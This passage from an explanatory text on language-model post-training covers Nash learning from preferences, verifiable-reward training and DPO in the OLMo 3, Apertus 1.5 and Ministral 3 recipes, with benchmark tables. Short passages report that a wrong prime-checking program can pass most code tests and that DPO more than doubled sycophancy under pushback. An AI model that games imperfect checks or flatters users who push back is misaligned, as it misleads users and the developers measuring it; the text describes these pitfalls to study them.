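where η plays the role of β. IPO's optimal policy has the same form, but in DNO both the opponent and the reference policy change in every round. DNO trains the next policy with a version of DPO's loss that replaces the label with a probability, σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, this probability never exceeds 73%, so even a unanimous preference has a finite target. If every update is exact, each policy wins at least half its comparisons with the previous one, and an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds approaches the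 equilibrium.

Calculating exact win rates is impractical, so developers use a simplified version. Tsai and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated them alongside an answer of its own. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on pairs whose ratings differed enough. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B Instruct's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

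The simplified version gives up the main advantage of Nash learning, which is that it can represent cyclic preferences. If a judge scores each response separately and rates A above B and B above C, it has also rated A above C, so the ratings can't form a cycle. DPO's loss also assumes one implicit reward per response, and treating every large difference in rating as a certain preference brings back the problem of unanimous labels. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's guarantees don't apply to this version.

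Their results are therefore better evidence for repeated rounds of DPO with a strong teacher. In separate runs, leaving out the teacher's answers was one of three changes that each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. GPT-4o also judged the final test, which may have exaggerated the gain. But when a larger Llama model replaced GPT-4o as the rater during training, the smaller Llama kept 62% of its improvement, so GPT-4o's preference for its own style is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Each result comes from a single run.

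Even an exact equilibrium depends on the raters being right. If 70% of them prefer the wrong answer about rice, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. With exact DNO updates at η = 0.1, a policy that starts out giving the wrong answer 1% of the time gives it 7% of the time after one round, 80% after three and 99.6% after five. The first round has the same effect as IPO, but later rounds increase the percentage further because each starts from the latest policy.

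*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang et al., 2025) extends the game to many players. Each policy competes against a population of opponents, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model. This is meant to capture more varied preferences, but adding opponents can't correct a mistake that most raters share.

### Automatic checks and their limits

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference judgments with automatic checks. Each prompt comes with something a program can check the response against, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, a set of tests for code, or a rule about format. A response usually earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and reinforcement learning trains the model to maximize the average reward.

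OLMo 3's developers used a version of GRPO, which learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, there is nothing to learn, so the training program discards the group and samples more prompts.

A program that only compares the final answer with the correct one gives no reward for a confident tone. Unlike a reward model's scores, this comparison also remains reliable when the policy starts to write unusual responses. This may help explain why Ettinger and colleagues could remove the KL penalty, a common practice in RLVR. They report that removing it caused neither overoptimization nor instability.

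The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, a version that reasons at length before answering, improved substantially during this stage. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, rose from 75.9% to 88.2%. The training data included the kinds of instructions IFEval uses, but the model's score on IFBench, which uses unfamiliar ones, also rose, from 28.3% to 41.6%.

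In a separate control experiment, Ettinger and colleagues trained the OLMo 3 base model with random rewards. Its benchmark scores didn't improve, which suggests that the gains from real rewards didn't come only from test questions the model had memorized in earlier training.

Many useful answers, such as advice about a dense sourdough loaf, can't be checked automatically. The final stage of OLMo 3 Think's training, reinforcement learning, therefore still relies partly on an AI judge. About a fifth of the prompts in that stage were general chat, and a language model scored the responses, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer.

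A check can also miss part of what matters. A program that counts the words in an answer doesn't measure whether they make sense. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a model only on IFEval's kind of instructions, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. Training on a mixture of tasks prevented this, which they attribute to the AI judge's scores for chat.

Tests for code can also reward a wrong program. Suppose a program must decide whether a number is prime, and the tests cover every number from 1 to 100. A program that always answers "no" passes 75 of them, so a reward based on the share of tests passed would be 0.75. A rule that requires passing every test would give it no reward. OLMo 3 tried both rules, while Apertus 1.5 used the stricter one.

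The tests may be wrong. For several of OLMo 3's datasets, language models wrote both the tests and a sample solution. The developers kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests it failed. This removes many errors, but wrong tests remain if the models misread the problem in the same way when writing the solution and the tests.

An AI judge can sometimes do as well as a programmatic check, even when one is available. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of training the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model after SFT. Their judge rated how helpful each response was and didn't run a program to check whether it followed the instructions. The table shows scores on IFEval and on Multi-IF, a similar test with longer conversations.

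| Training after SFT | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO with an AI judge | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO with an AI judge | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| RLVR | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| RLVR, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO matched RLVR on IFEval and came close on Multi-IF, while offline DPO helped much less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLVR, since less than a quarter of its training examples concerned instruction following. Using both online DPO and RLVR gave the best scores.

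### DPO in published training recipes

Several recent reports describe how developers combine these methods in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they don't show how developers train the largest closed models. Besides the reports on OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5, they include *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of small models from the French company Mistral AI.

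| Model | Order of training | Source of DPO's labels | Responses used for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Pairs of strong and weak models; GPT judge | Fixed |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | SFT, RLVR, DPO, SDPO | AI judge | Fresh |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | SFT, RLVR, DPO | AI judges | Fixed, then fresh |
| Ministral 3 Instruct | SFT, DPO | Pairwise reward model | Fresh |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning | SFT, GRPO, DPO | Pairwise reward model | Fresh |

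*Limite 1B* (2026) describes a more complicated training sequence for a smaller model: a long stage of imitating another model, a short DPO run, and then three rounds of reinforcement learning with brief SFT stages between them.

OLMo 3 uses DPO to improve a model's abilities after imitation has stopped helping. One experiment started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. Training it to imitate answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 lowered its average score on ten tests from 70.3% to 64.5%. Using DPO instead, to make it prefer those same answers over ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, raised the average to 72.9%.

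DPO also made the model more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem at least once in 32 attempts. Ettinger and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO extended what the model could do. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generally describes offline preference training as improving behavior already within a model's reach. The two views are compatible if the model could solve these problems before DPO but usually needed more than 32 attempts.

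Reinforcement learning also worked better after DPO than after SFT alone. The 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 71.9% when RLVR followed SFT directly and 74.1% when DPO came between them, although each figure comes from a single evaluation. The table shows what each stage added to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Instruct.

| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
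| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO brought the largest gain in chat, and RLVR brought the largest gain in competition mathematics but reversed about a third of DPO's improvement on AlpacaEval 2. Side effects may not show up in benchmarks like these. Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled sycophancy under pushback in the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, and RLVR didn't bring it back down.

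Limiting length differences in OLMo 3's preference pairs shortened the model's answers and lowered its mathematics scores after DPO. But after RLVR, the model did better than one trained without the limit. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that shorter reasoning let the 7-billion-parameter model make better use of the 8,000 tokens it could write during reinforcement learning.

Apertus 1.5 and Ministral 3 Reasoning use DPO after reinforcement learning, partly to repair the harm reinforcement learning does to conversation. After RLVR, the larger Apertus model's answers averaged 253 tokens. DPO raised the average to 495 and the AlpacaEval score from 25.9 to 59.4, while instruction-following scores changed by no more than a point. Longer answers may account for some of the AlpacaEval gain, but scores in mathematics, reasoning and safety also rose. Online DPO alone had made this model's answers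 short and brittle, so Xu and colleagues ran offline DPO before it.

Mistral's version of online DPO draws on all three sources of feedback. A pairwise reward model, like the preference model in Nash learning, predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The DPO loss then weights both possible labels by the predicted probabilities, so a narrow preference isn't treated as certain. An automatic rule also marks any response stuck in an endless loop as the loser. Liu and colleagues report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO.

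Mistral added online DPO to the training of its reasoning models because models trained to solve hard problems often converse less well. It substantially improved chat scores for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no significant gain on public benchmarks, but Mistral released the DPO version because it did better in the company's own human evaluations.
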